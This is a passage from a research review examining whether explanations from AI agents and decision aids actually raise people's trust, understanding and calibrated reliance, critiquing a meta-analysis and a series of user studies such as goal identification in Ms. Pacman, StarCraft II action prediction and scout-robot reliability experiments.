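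Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability "does indeed bolster trust". This causal claim requires experiments in which researchers randomly assigned who got an explanation. The paper reports one pooled figure without separating randomised experiments from surveys, in which people rate both how explainable a system is and how far they trust it. Two details suggest that surveys supplied much of the data. The selection criteria mention composite reliability, a statistic that survey researchers use to check their questionnaires. The precision of the pooled result also implies roughly 35,000 participants, or nearly 400 per study, more than in any of the experiments on agents described below. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews, observation and similar methods, and it is unclear how these produced a correlation to pool.

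Pooling experiments with surveys could hide a large difference between them. If half the studies were experiments with a true correlation of 0.10 and the other half were surveys with a true correlation of 0.29, the average and spread would match the published figures. The effect of giving someone an explanation would then be about half the pooled estimate. The search may also have missed relevant experiments, because it covered computer science and required the word "explainability", while human-factors researchers usually use the word "transparency".

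The review of clinicians has a similar weakness. In one of its five positive studies, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this is only their own opinion about the cause. In another, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found the results more explainable were more inclined to trust the system. When Gaube and colleagues showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations, the annotations had no meaningful effect on the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses, though they helped the non-radiologists diagnose more accurately. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten studies.

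### Rated explainability and random assignment

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of evidence from the same 286 people. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions about what those people would prefer or do. A virtual agent, a decision aid in this report's terms, suggested an answer to each question. Its suggestions were wrong on five of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when a suggestion was wrong, they gave reasons for the wrong answer.

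Silva and his colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of seven types of explanation or to no explanation. Participants then completed the Jian trust questionnaire and a new 30-item questionnaire on how explainable the agent was.

| Explanation | Average rated explainability (30 to 210) | Average trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
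| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more. The correlation was 0.56, nearly three times the pooled figure from the meta-analysis. But trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. It averaged 62.7 across the seven explanation groups, slightly below the 63.1 for people who saw no explanation. The type of explanation also made no significant difference to how often people accepted the agent's advice.

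The ratings from the group without explanations help to account for the gap. This group saw no explanations in the main task, yet its average score on items such as "The explanations were useful" was 158 out of 210. The questionnaire must therefore have measured something besides the quality of explanations, perhaps a general liking for the agent. People who like the agent will tend to rate it highly on both explainability and trust, so the two scores will correlate even if explanations have no effect. Silva and colleagues state that they did not investigate causation, but they write in their discussion that they "confirmed the intuition that an explainable agent is inherently more trustworthy", which the comparison between the randomised groups does not support.

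It does not rule out a small effect, though. The three explanations that people rated most explainable also had the three highest trust averages, all above the group that got no explanation. With about 36 people per group, two groups would have to differ by nearly 5 points to reach significance, and the largest advantage over no explanation was 3.1 points. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, so by the end they had seen how often the agent's advice was wrong, and explanations may have added little.

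### A cooking robot and a rescue drone

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. These agents have explicit goals, beliefs about their situation and preferences among their options, so software can build an explanation from the items that led to an action. A full explanation lists all of those items, while a contrastive one lists only those that help explain why the agent did one thing instead of another.

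Winikoff illustrates the difference between full and contrastive explanations with an agent that picks up its own staff card and goes to the office kitchen to fetch coffee. The full explanation for picking up the card has six parts, including that a colleague who could have provided better coffee was out, and that the agent prefers free kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. The contrastive explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers to use it.

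People read scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, three for each system. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group also read full explanations, another read contrastive explanations, and a third read none. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people, about 35 in each group.

Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.17 and 3.5. These results are at least as consistent with long explanations lowering trust, and short ones avoiding that, as with well-made explanations raising it. Had the study left out the group that read no explanation, its results would have looked like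 evidence for the second interpretation.

In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were also significantly less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. Alternatively, each extra reason may give readers something to disagree with. For example, readers who like good coffee may not object to the agent going to the kitchen until they read that the agent could have gone to the shop.

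The participants never saw either system at work, so the results concern first impressions from text. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answer to a single question about trust did not match their answers to a longer trust questionnaire. Such inconsistency may indicate careless answering, but the filter depends on reported trust, the outcome under study. If explanations affected who answered inconsistently, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

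Before they read about the systems, participants had also rated their trust in technology in general, which correlated with their trust in the robot at 0.52 and in the drone at 0.38. This general attitude could produce a misleading correlation between explainability and trust in the surveys that a meta-analysis combines. If it correlated at 0.45 with people's trust in a system and also at 0.45 with their rating of how explainable the system is, the two ratings would correlate at 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, even if neither affected the other. Atf and Lewis found almost exactly this correlation.

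### Three displays for an Army robot

The US Army Research Laboratory study *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) varied the level of information rather than the wording. In it, 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. The basic display had icons showing the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. A second version added map zones that marked dangers and advantages, such as possible shelling, radio jamming or easy terrain. A third added the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and the uncertainty about the zones. Fifteen students used each version. The researchers predicted that trust would rise with transparency, although Chen and her co-authors had not expected this in their paper on the SAT model.

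The students completed an adaptation of the Jian trust scale and a scale for trust in robots before the task and again after it.

| Display | Adapted Jian scale, before and after | Robot trust scale (0 to 100), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Status icons | 54.6, 52.7 | 65.6, 65.3 |
| Icons and zones | 57.2, 60.7 | 75.3, 79.0 |
| Icons, zones, projections and uncertainty | 61.5, 60.1 | 73.8, 73.0 |

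Only the middle level of information raised average trust. On the adapted Jian scale, the change over time differed between the displays (p = 0.045), but follow-up comparisons found no significant difference between any pair. On the robot trust scale, the change did not differ reliably between displays (p = 0.68). With two such tests, chance alone can produce at least one result below 0.05 up to about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence.

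On a third questionnaire, which the students completed only after the task, both richer displays scored higher than the icons alone. However, the students who saw only icons had reported the lowest trust on the other two scales before they used the display, so the later gap may have little to do with the display.

If the middle display had an advantage, it may have come from what the students looked at. Eleven of the 15 students who used it named the zones as a useful part of the display. Only three of those with the fullest display named the zones, while 12 named the status icons, much like the students who had only the icons. The extra information in the fullest display may have led students to rely on the simplest part of the screen. The zones also gave the students new facts about the terrain, so even a real rise in trust might reflect a more useful map as much as insight into the robot's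 reasoning.

Boyce and colleagues say that their study is best treated as a pilot because its groups were small. Every display included information about the robot's state, so the study also cannot show whether the basic icons raised trust. Its participants were students, whereas more recent Army research, such as *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), deals with the demands of flying.

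### Explanations before and after an automated car acts

The clearest experimental rise in trust comes from a driving simulator. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a real car body surrounded by screens, which simulated a fully self-driving car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained its action seven seconds beforehand, for example by saying that an oversized vehicle was blocking the road and the car was slowing down. On a third, it gave the explanation within a second after acting. On the remaining drive, it explained its proposed action and asked for permission.

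People reported the most trust when the explanation came before the car acted. Their trust was significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), an explanation afterwards (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). But when the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" drives, trust did not differ significantly from the drive without an explanation (p = 0.48). They concluded that an explanation raises trust only if it comes before the car acts.

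This fits the mixed results of earlier driving studies. Du and colleagues note that Forster and co-workers (2017) found higher trust when a car announced its actions in advance. In a study by Körber and co-workers (2018), the car explained its requests for the driver to take over only after making them. They found no significant rise in trust, although drivers felt they understood the system better.

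Timing may matter because an explanation given in advance also serves as a warning. A driver who hears that the car is about to slow down will not be startled when it does, even without knowing why. The experiment had no drive in which the car announced its action without giving a reason, so it cannot show whether a warning alone would have worked as well. The incidents also differed between conditions. For instance, participants met a swerving vehicle in the drive without explanations, but heavy traffic, an oversized vehicle and an approaching police car in the drive with advance explanations. Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from the incidents.

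The way researchers ask about trust can change the result. On a questionnaire about qualities such as competence and dependability, the car that asked for permission scored below the one that explained and then acted. When participants instead ranked the four drives by trust, these two came out about equal, and both ranked well above the others. Participants considered the car that asked for permission less intelligent, and Du and colleagues suggest that people's own idea of trust may differ from the questionnaire's.

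### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

An explanation can also describe an agent's general weaknesses instead of its reasons for a particular action. In three studies with students at Cameron University, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003, *The role of trust in automation reliance*) found that people trusted an automated decision aid more after hearing why it goes wrong. The students viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Here too, the aid gave one-off advice.

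At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Students with that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

A likely reason is that the explanation changes how people interpret a mistake. Without one, an aid that reports a soldier in an empty patch of woodland may seem broken, and the user starts to doubt its other answers too. A user who knows what can confuse the aid may see the same mistake as a known limitation and keep using it. This is reasonable if the aid is usually right. But the explanation doesn't reduce the aid's errors, and if the aid is often wrong, it gives the user a reason to excuse errors that should lower their trust.

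Greater reliance on an aid can improve decisions when the aid is usually right and worsen them when it is often wrong. A trust questionnaire could record the same rise in both cases, so higher reported trust is not necessarily a success.

Later studies suggest that explanations can also cause misplaced trust in cases that don't involve camouflaged soldiers. In a study by Wang and her co-workers, explanations raised trust in a robot with a broken camera. In 2026, Nguyen and his co-workers found that people who got explanations of drone alerts became much less likely to resist wrong verdicts. Most of the experiments on agents could not have detected such harm. The car in the driving simulator responded sensibly to every incident, so any extra trust in it was justified. Boyce and his co-workers varied the display but not the robot's reliability. To find out whether a rise in trust is justified,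 researchers need to give the same explanations for a good agent and a poor one, as the scout-robot study did.

User studies also need to count some falls in trust as successes. Peters and Scharlau argue that people's ability to review an AI's decision critically, and to distrust it, deserves as much study as ways of building trust. Winikoff's full explanations made some people doubt systems that had behaved correctly, which was a drawback. If the pancake robot had turned a raw pancake because it wrongly believed the pancake was ready, the same doubt would have been justified, and an explanation that produced it would have been successful.

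## Whether explanations help people understand and predict the agent

The case for giving operators explanations assumes that explanations help them understand the agent. Trust ratings cannot show whether they do, because an explanation can make people feel better about a system without teaching them how it works. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations of an optimisation aid raised people's total score on a trust questionnaire but not their ratings of how understandable and predictable the aid was.

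Researchers therefore have to test understanding separately, and many do not. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers often evaluate explanations of reinforcement-learning agents without human participants. Those who do recruit participants commonly ask how clear or satisfying an explanation was, which only records opinions. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to ask questions whose answers researchers can check.

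### Questions with a right answer

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate such questions with a small game world in which an agent controls a soldier whose main task is to protect farmers from skeletons.

| What participants have to work out | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will the soldier move north, south, east or west, or attack? | People can often guess it, and one step says little about an agent that takes thousands |
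| The overall goal | Is the soldier protecting the farmer, hunting skeletons or trying to die? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| The sub-goal | Is the soldier making for the nearest bridge or the skeletons' cave? | There is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal |
| The effect of a change | Would the soldier act differently if the farmer stood three tiles closer? | A counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer |

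The test used in a study limits what the explanations can contain. If participants must predict the agent's next action, researchers have to withhold any explanation that states that action, although operators might find those explanations the most useful.

If participants can see an explanation of the current situation while they answer, the test measures how well they read that explanation, but if they must rely on what earlier explanations taught them, it measures whether they have learned how the agent behaves. The second kind of test is closer to supervision, where an operator must anticipate problems in situations that nobody has explained yet.

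### Identifying Ms. Pacman's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to work out what agents were trying to achieve in the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The player steers Ms. Pacman through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Energy pills briefly turn the ghosts blue, which makes them edible. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different goal:

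- to eat dots;
- to eat energy pills and blue ghosts;
- to survive;
- to lose a life as fast as possible.

They included the last goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that looks irrational, as someone debugging a faulty agent would need to.

Each question showed a moment in the game with an explanation of how one agent made decisions, and participants chose among the four goals. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type.

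| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar training situation | A video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

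Someone who guessed on all 400 questions would usually score between 21% and 29%. By that standard, neither the next-action sentences nor the saliency maps helped detectably.

The reward forecasts did better mainly because one goal was easy to spot. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but identified the other three only about 30% of the time on average. During training, this agent lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so its forecasts were negative while the others' were positive, and participants could recognize it by the minus sign alone. To tell the other agents apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

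With the next-action sentences, people did best on the agent that was trying to survive, scoring 46.5%. But they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, when it was the right answer to only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that participants preferred to believe that the agents had sensible goals.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. To infer a goal from a saliency map, a viewer has to assume that the agent's neural network responds to the same features that a person with that goal would look at. If the map highlights the dots beside Ms. Pacman, a viewer may conclude that the agent is after the dots, but the network may be using them for something else, such as to identify the agent's position in the maze. When that assumption is wrong, viewers tend to make the same mistake. Of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to lose a life, 37 were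 that it was trying to eat dots, and no other answer was given more than 25 times. This pattern of errors is the evidence that the maps misled viewers, since the overall accuracy of 22.5% was too close to chance to show it.

Even with the videos, people were wrong almost half the time. They identified the dot-eating agent correctly in 41 answers but mistook it for the one that ate pills and ghosts in 46, probably because the two strategies overlap.

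The study had no group that answered without an explanation, but such a group should have scored about 25%. The researchers paired each of 20 game situations with explanations for all four agents, so the situation alone gave no clue to the agent's goal. The study doesn't show whether the explanations improve on simply watching the agent play, which is how most operators get to know one. The most successful explanation was itself a video of the agent playing, and a group that watched ordinary footage of the same length might have done just as well. In that case, the benefit would come from seeing more behaviour rather than from learning the reasons for it.

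### Predicting moves in strategy games

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) included a group that received no explanations. The study's 120 participants watched an agent play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army to destroy their opponent's.

The researchers began with a hand-drawn graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and through which actions. While the agent trained, their software learned how strong each effect was. To explain why the agent chose one action over another, the software traces both actions through the graph to the agent's rewards and reports where the paths differ. For example, if someone asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the explanation is that the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

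Participants watched five short clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score (0 to 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal, short version | 10.90 |
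| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Names a variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Short causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) or explanations that only named a variable (p = 0.034). Scores barely changed when the researchers gave no credit for "I don't know". With that scoring, participants made about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with short causal explanations, and just over four with no explanation. Naming a variable made almost no difference compared with no explanation (p = 0.93), so the benefit depended on the explanation's content.

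These results support the premise that explanations improve understanding, but the participants may have come to understand the game better, rather than the agent. On average, they rated their StarCraft II experience at 2 out of 5, and the causal explanations taught them how buildings and units contribute to winning. That knowledge would help them predict any competent player. The graph models how actions affect the game, not what happens inside the agent's neural network, so people could also have learned to predict the agent without learning its actual reasons.

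Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, set a harder test using a simple strategy game they built. The agent controls a tank and must attack one of four objects each turn. It scores points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, predicted the agent's choice at 14 decision points. They saw the explanation only after each prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier turns.

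One group saw saliency maps. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's forecast for each possible attack into amounts such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly town. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against what the agent's designers knew.

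People who saw both types of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). But at three decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest prediction accuracy, and the group with neither had the highest. No group's predictions improved over the session.

Anderson and his colleagues attribute the poor predictions partly to overload, since some participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they also report that participants who saw reward bars found the task significantly more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

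Prediction and description can also diverge because a correct prediction does not prove that someone understands the agent. At one of the three decision points, a participant who had seen no explanation correctly predicted the agent's target "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects", yet the agent's designers wanted it to prefer large, healthy targets. The participant's rule worked on that turn but would have failed on many others. Descriptions can also overstate understanding, since participants earned marks for stating that the agent tried to maximise its score, which the reward bars more or less displayed. Of the 46 people who mentioned this goal, 36 had seen the bars.

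The experiment's most useful result for operators is that only eight of the 124 participants noticed a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen reward bars. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side while trying random actions, and it learned to expect heavy penalties for this. It stopped taking random actions after training, but its forecasts still included the penalties. The bars therefore made the flaw visible, but most people who saw them still missed it.

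### Feeling that one understands

How well people think they understand an agent poorly predicts how well they do on such tests. Towers and his colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in every answer and, after they had finished with each type of explanation, how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Answers given confidently | Confident answers that were correct | All answers that were correct |
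|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training situation | 3.56 | 68% | 57% | 53% |
| Next action | 3.50 | 55% | 28% | 29% |
| Saliency map | 3.23 | 47% | 24% | 23% |
| Reward forecast | 3.01 | 45% | 37% | 35% |

Participants rated the next-action sentences almost as highly as the videos, but did little better than chance with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these gave the second-best results. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and participants may have thought they understood the agent because they understood the sentence.

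Within each type of explanation, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's rated understanding and their accuracy. This result is weaker than the comparison between types because each person answered only four questions per type. One lucky guess raises a person's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and that much noise could hide a real correlation.

People can also improve on a test without feeling that they understand more. In the StarCraft II experiment, the short causal explanations improved predictions but did not significantly raise participants' agreement that they understood (p = 0.50 against no explanation). Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) found a sharper contrast in *GANterfactual-RL*, using three Pacman agents with different goals. Some participants saw only game situations and the agent's action in each. Others also saw an altered picture of each situation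 in which the agent would have acted differently. All participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent. The altered pictures raised the average score from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3 (p = 0.001).

Those participants were no more satisfied with what they had seen. The researchers tested only for a rise in satisfaction, and the p-value of 0.996 suggests that satisfaction fell. The gain in understanding may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the altered pictures, a rule that could not apply to the comparison group. After all exclusions, 23 of 30 people remained in the group with the altered pictures, and all 30 in the comparison group.

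Such results may occur because learning about a system makes people aware of how much they don't know. *Information That Matters* (2024), an interview study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, describes similar earlier findings in which people did better on tests of understanding but felt they understood less, a loss of confidence that could be useful for an operator.

### Whether understanding produces trust

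Madumal and colleagues tested this link directly. They expected participants to predict the agent better, and they expected a better understanding of its strategy to promote trust in it. Participants rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the groups. Groups that had become better at predicting the agent did not rate it as significantly more predictable.

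With 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also compared the groups' average trust but did not report whether the people who predicted the agent best trusted it most, which would have tested their hypothesis more directly. They suggest that people may need more interaction before trust develops, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

If the agent was a poor player, the hypothesis was backwards, because people who understand a bad agent should trust it less. Suppose that people who know nothing about two route planners rate their trust in both at 4 out of 7. After good explanations, they learn that one planner is excellent and the other dangerous, and their ratings change to 6 and 2. The average is still 4, so a study that measured only average trust would find no effect, even though the explanations had helped people tell the excellent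 planner from the dangerous one.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by asking people to choose between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two Pacman agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. Participants who had seen the altered pictures understood the agents better but did not choose better. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, found a similar pattern with 121 people and two agents in a game about shooting a dragon. Participants predicted the agents' actions more accurately with the new explanations than with those from an existing method (76.2% against 70.9%). When asked which agent would keep costs down and which would finish quickly, the group with the new explanations was right 53% of the time and the other group 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was not significant.

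Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well also takes knowledge of the task. Someone may see that an agent chases blue ghosts but not know that blue ghosts are worth the most points. To judge an agent, an operator therefore has to know both how it behaves and what good behaviour looks like.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, gave people an unsafe agent. It had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced harmful moves on it. In a patched version, a safety mechanism protected the agent from these attacks. The 270 participants each received one of three kinds of explanation: the agent's estimates of reward and risk at particular moments; a chart that grouped similar situations and showed how the agent moved between them; or xSRL, which added the estimates to the chart. Participants answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation,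 why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct about unsafe agents | Correct about patched agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Chart only | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Chart with estimates (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

With every kind of explanation, people understood the unsafe agents less well than the patched ones, although operators most need to understand the unsafe ones. The researchers conclude that xSRL was the most effective, but it only tied with the plain chart on unsafe agents. On patched agents it led by about 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance.

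The two groups that understood the unsafe agents better were also better at choosing the safer agent, which is consistent with understanding leading to well-placed trust. But participants had also watched videos of the agent failing under attack and then succeeding with the patch, so they could have chosen correctly from the videos alone. The study had no group without explanations to show how many would have done so.

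A track record can affect trust more than explanations do in studies of one-off advice too. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people did not trust a very inaccurate classifier with any explanation, and they trusted a highly accurate one less when it came with an explanation. To isolate the role of understanding, a study with good and bad agents, like the scout-robot experiment, would also have to test what each person understood and check whether those who understood the bad agent trusted it least.

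### Scoring explanations by the repairs they make possible

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, propose a more practical test, in which understanding an agent means being able to repair it. Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, gives a developer a deliberately broken agent and one method of explaining it. The developer can use the method repeatedly, test ideas about what is wrong and then submit a repair. The score depends on how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

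repair score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance before the fault − performance when broken)

For example, if a fault cuts an agent's performance from 100 to 20 and the repair brings it back to 60, the score is 40/80, or 0.5. The researchers then subtract the score the same developer achieves without any explanation method. If that score is 0.4, the method's net score is 0.1.

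The planned faults include a data-centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and an agent that gives too little weight to distant rewards and so settles for small treasures nearby. Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark, but they expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the fault.

EvalXRL uses a language model that writes code in place of a human developer. This makes testing far cheaper than recruiting people, but the scores may not carry over to human readers. Pages of numbers that a language model can work through would exhaust a person, who may understand a picture immediately. The researchers suggest checking the model's results against interviews with about 12 people who have software experience. Until then, they would use the benchmark only to filter out unhelpful methods.

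Repairing an agent is a different job from operating one. The developer in the EvalXRL benchmark can read the agent's code, retrain it and run experiments, which an operator usually cannot do during a mission. The benchmark also does not measure whether an explanation overloads its reader or leads to well-placed trust. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method could score well by pointing straight to the repair without improving anyone's understanding of the agent.

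## Whether trust comes to match the agent's reliability

An operator can match trust to reliability in two ways. The first is calibration between agents. Someone who has worked with two scout robots, one always right and one with a broken camera, should trust the reliable one more. The second is calibration within an agent. Someone who works only with the faulty robot should trust it in buildings where its sensors agree and doubt it where the microphone contradicts the camera. The teammate's life depends on this second kind, because an operator who only distrusts the robot in general can't tell which of its declarations is wrong.

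An experiment with one level of reliability cannot test calibration between agents. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time and explanations raise average trust in it from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. The increase doesn't show whether trust is closer to the correct level, because no point on the scale corresponds to 75% reliability. Researchers therefore need at least two agents that differ in reliability, each tested with and without explanations. If explanations improve calibration, they should widen the gap in trust between the more reliable agent and the less reliable one.

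A study can measure calibration within an agent using only one agent, as long as that agent makes some mistakes. Researchers usually compare how often people accept the agent's output when it is right and when it is wrong. Strictly speaking, this measures reliance, not trust.

### A faulty robot that people trusted like a perfect one

The scout-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues can test both kinds of calibration because it paired each of two levels of robot ability with each of three kinds of message. The analysis covered 140 people. Trust here means their average rating of the robot's ability over three missions.

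| Robot and message | Trust (1 to 7) | Declarations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, no explanation | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| Faulty camera, no explanation | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
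| Faulty camera, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Without explanations, people trusted the good robot about two points more than the faulty one. The gap was only 0.03 points when the robots stated their confidence, and half a point when they gave sensor readings. The effect of explanations on trust depended strongly on the robot's ability (p < 0.0001). Judging by the gap, explanations made trust match the robots' reliability less closely.

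Yet people made much better decisions with the faulty robot when it explained itself. The published averages allow a rough estimate of what changed. One declaration in six was wrong. If *h* is the share of right declarations that people followed and *f* the share of wrong ones, then:

declarations followed = (5/6)*h* + (1/6)*f*

correct decisions = (5/6)*h* + (1/6)(1 − *f*)

Solving these for the faulty robot suggests that people without explanations followed about 78% of its right declarations and 57% of its wrong ones. With confidence statements, they followed about 96% of the right ones and 28% of the wrong ones. The estimate assumes that every group met wrong declarations equally often, which may not be quite true, because a fatal mistake sent the team back to the start. Still, the difference is large enough to mean that people's trust matched the correctness of the faulty robot's individual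 declarations much better with confidence statements.

One interpretation is that the trust scores no longer reflected the robot's ability. The explanations did not repair the camera, but people rated the faulty robot almost as highly as a perfect one. That could be dangerous if conditions changed. If the microphone also failed, for example, the robot might report high confidence in a wrong declaration, and a teammate who thought highly of its ability would have little reason to hesitate.

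Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the explanations made the robot more useful. A robot that reports low confidence at the right moments is a better teammate than a robot that has the same camera but doesn't report it. When the robots stated their confidence, people completed as many missions with the faulty robot as with the perfect one. On this view, people rated the robot and its messages together, and trusted the two robots equally because the results were equal.

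The data fit both readings. To separate them, the researchers could have asked people how often each robot's declarations were wrong, or removed the explanations for a fourth mission to see whether people still followed the faulty robot as readily. People used the messages well, so much of the rise in trust probably came from the robot being more useful. But it would have been impossible to tell from the trust scores alone which robot needed a new camera.

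### Telling good advice from bad, and leaning towards yes

Operators may accept more correct advice because they have become better at recognising it, or because they accept more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that operators form an impression of how sound each piece of advice is, and accept the advice if that impression is above some cut-off. Correct advice tends to seem sounder than incorrect advice, but not always.

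Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, in standard deviations. At zero, the operator cannot tell them apart. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative value means that the operator leans towards accepting. If H is the share of right advice accepted, F the share of wrong advice accepted, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

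d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In an invented example, a better display raises acceptance of right advice from 75% to 88%, while acceptance of wrong advice stays at 40%.

| | Plain display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 75% | 88% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 1.43 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.21 | −0.46 |

The better display has raised sensitivity by half, and the operator makes more correct decisions. The whole gain comes from accepting more right advice, and the operator catches no more of the aid's errors than before. If the bias had stayed at −0.21, the same sensitivity would have cut acceptance of wrong advice to about 31%. A paper that reported only d′ could therefore describe a real improvement that would not help prevent accidents.

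### Fuller displays for choosing an uncrewed vehicle

The invented example closely follows what happened in the experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In each of 200 trials, 131 students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. They had up to 25 seconds to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and chance of discovery, allowing for the importance of each and for conditions such as rain along the route. A decision aid called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Students could accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and after each trial they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

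Every student did half the trials with a plain display, which showed how heavily the aid weighted each criterion. For the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of its calculations. If the aid had missed some rain, the chart lacked the rain symbol, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it compared only different amounts of explanation.

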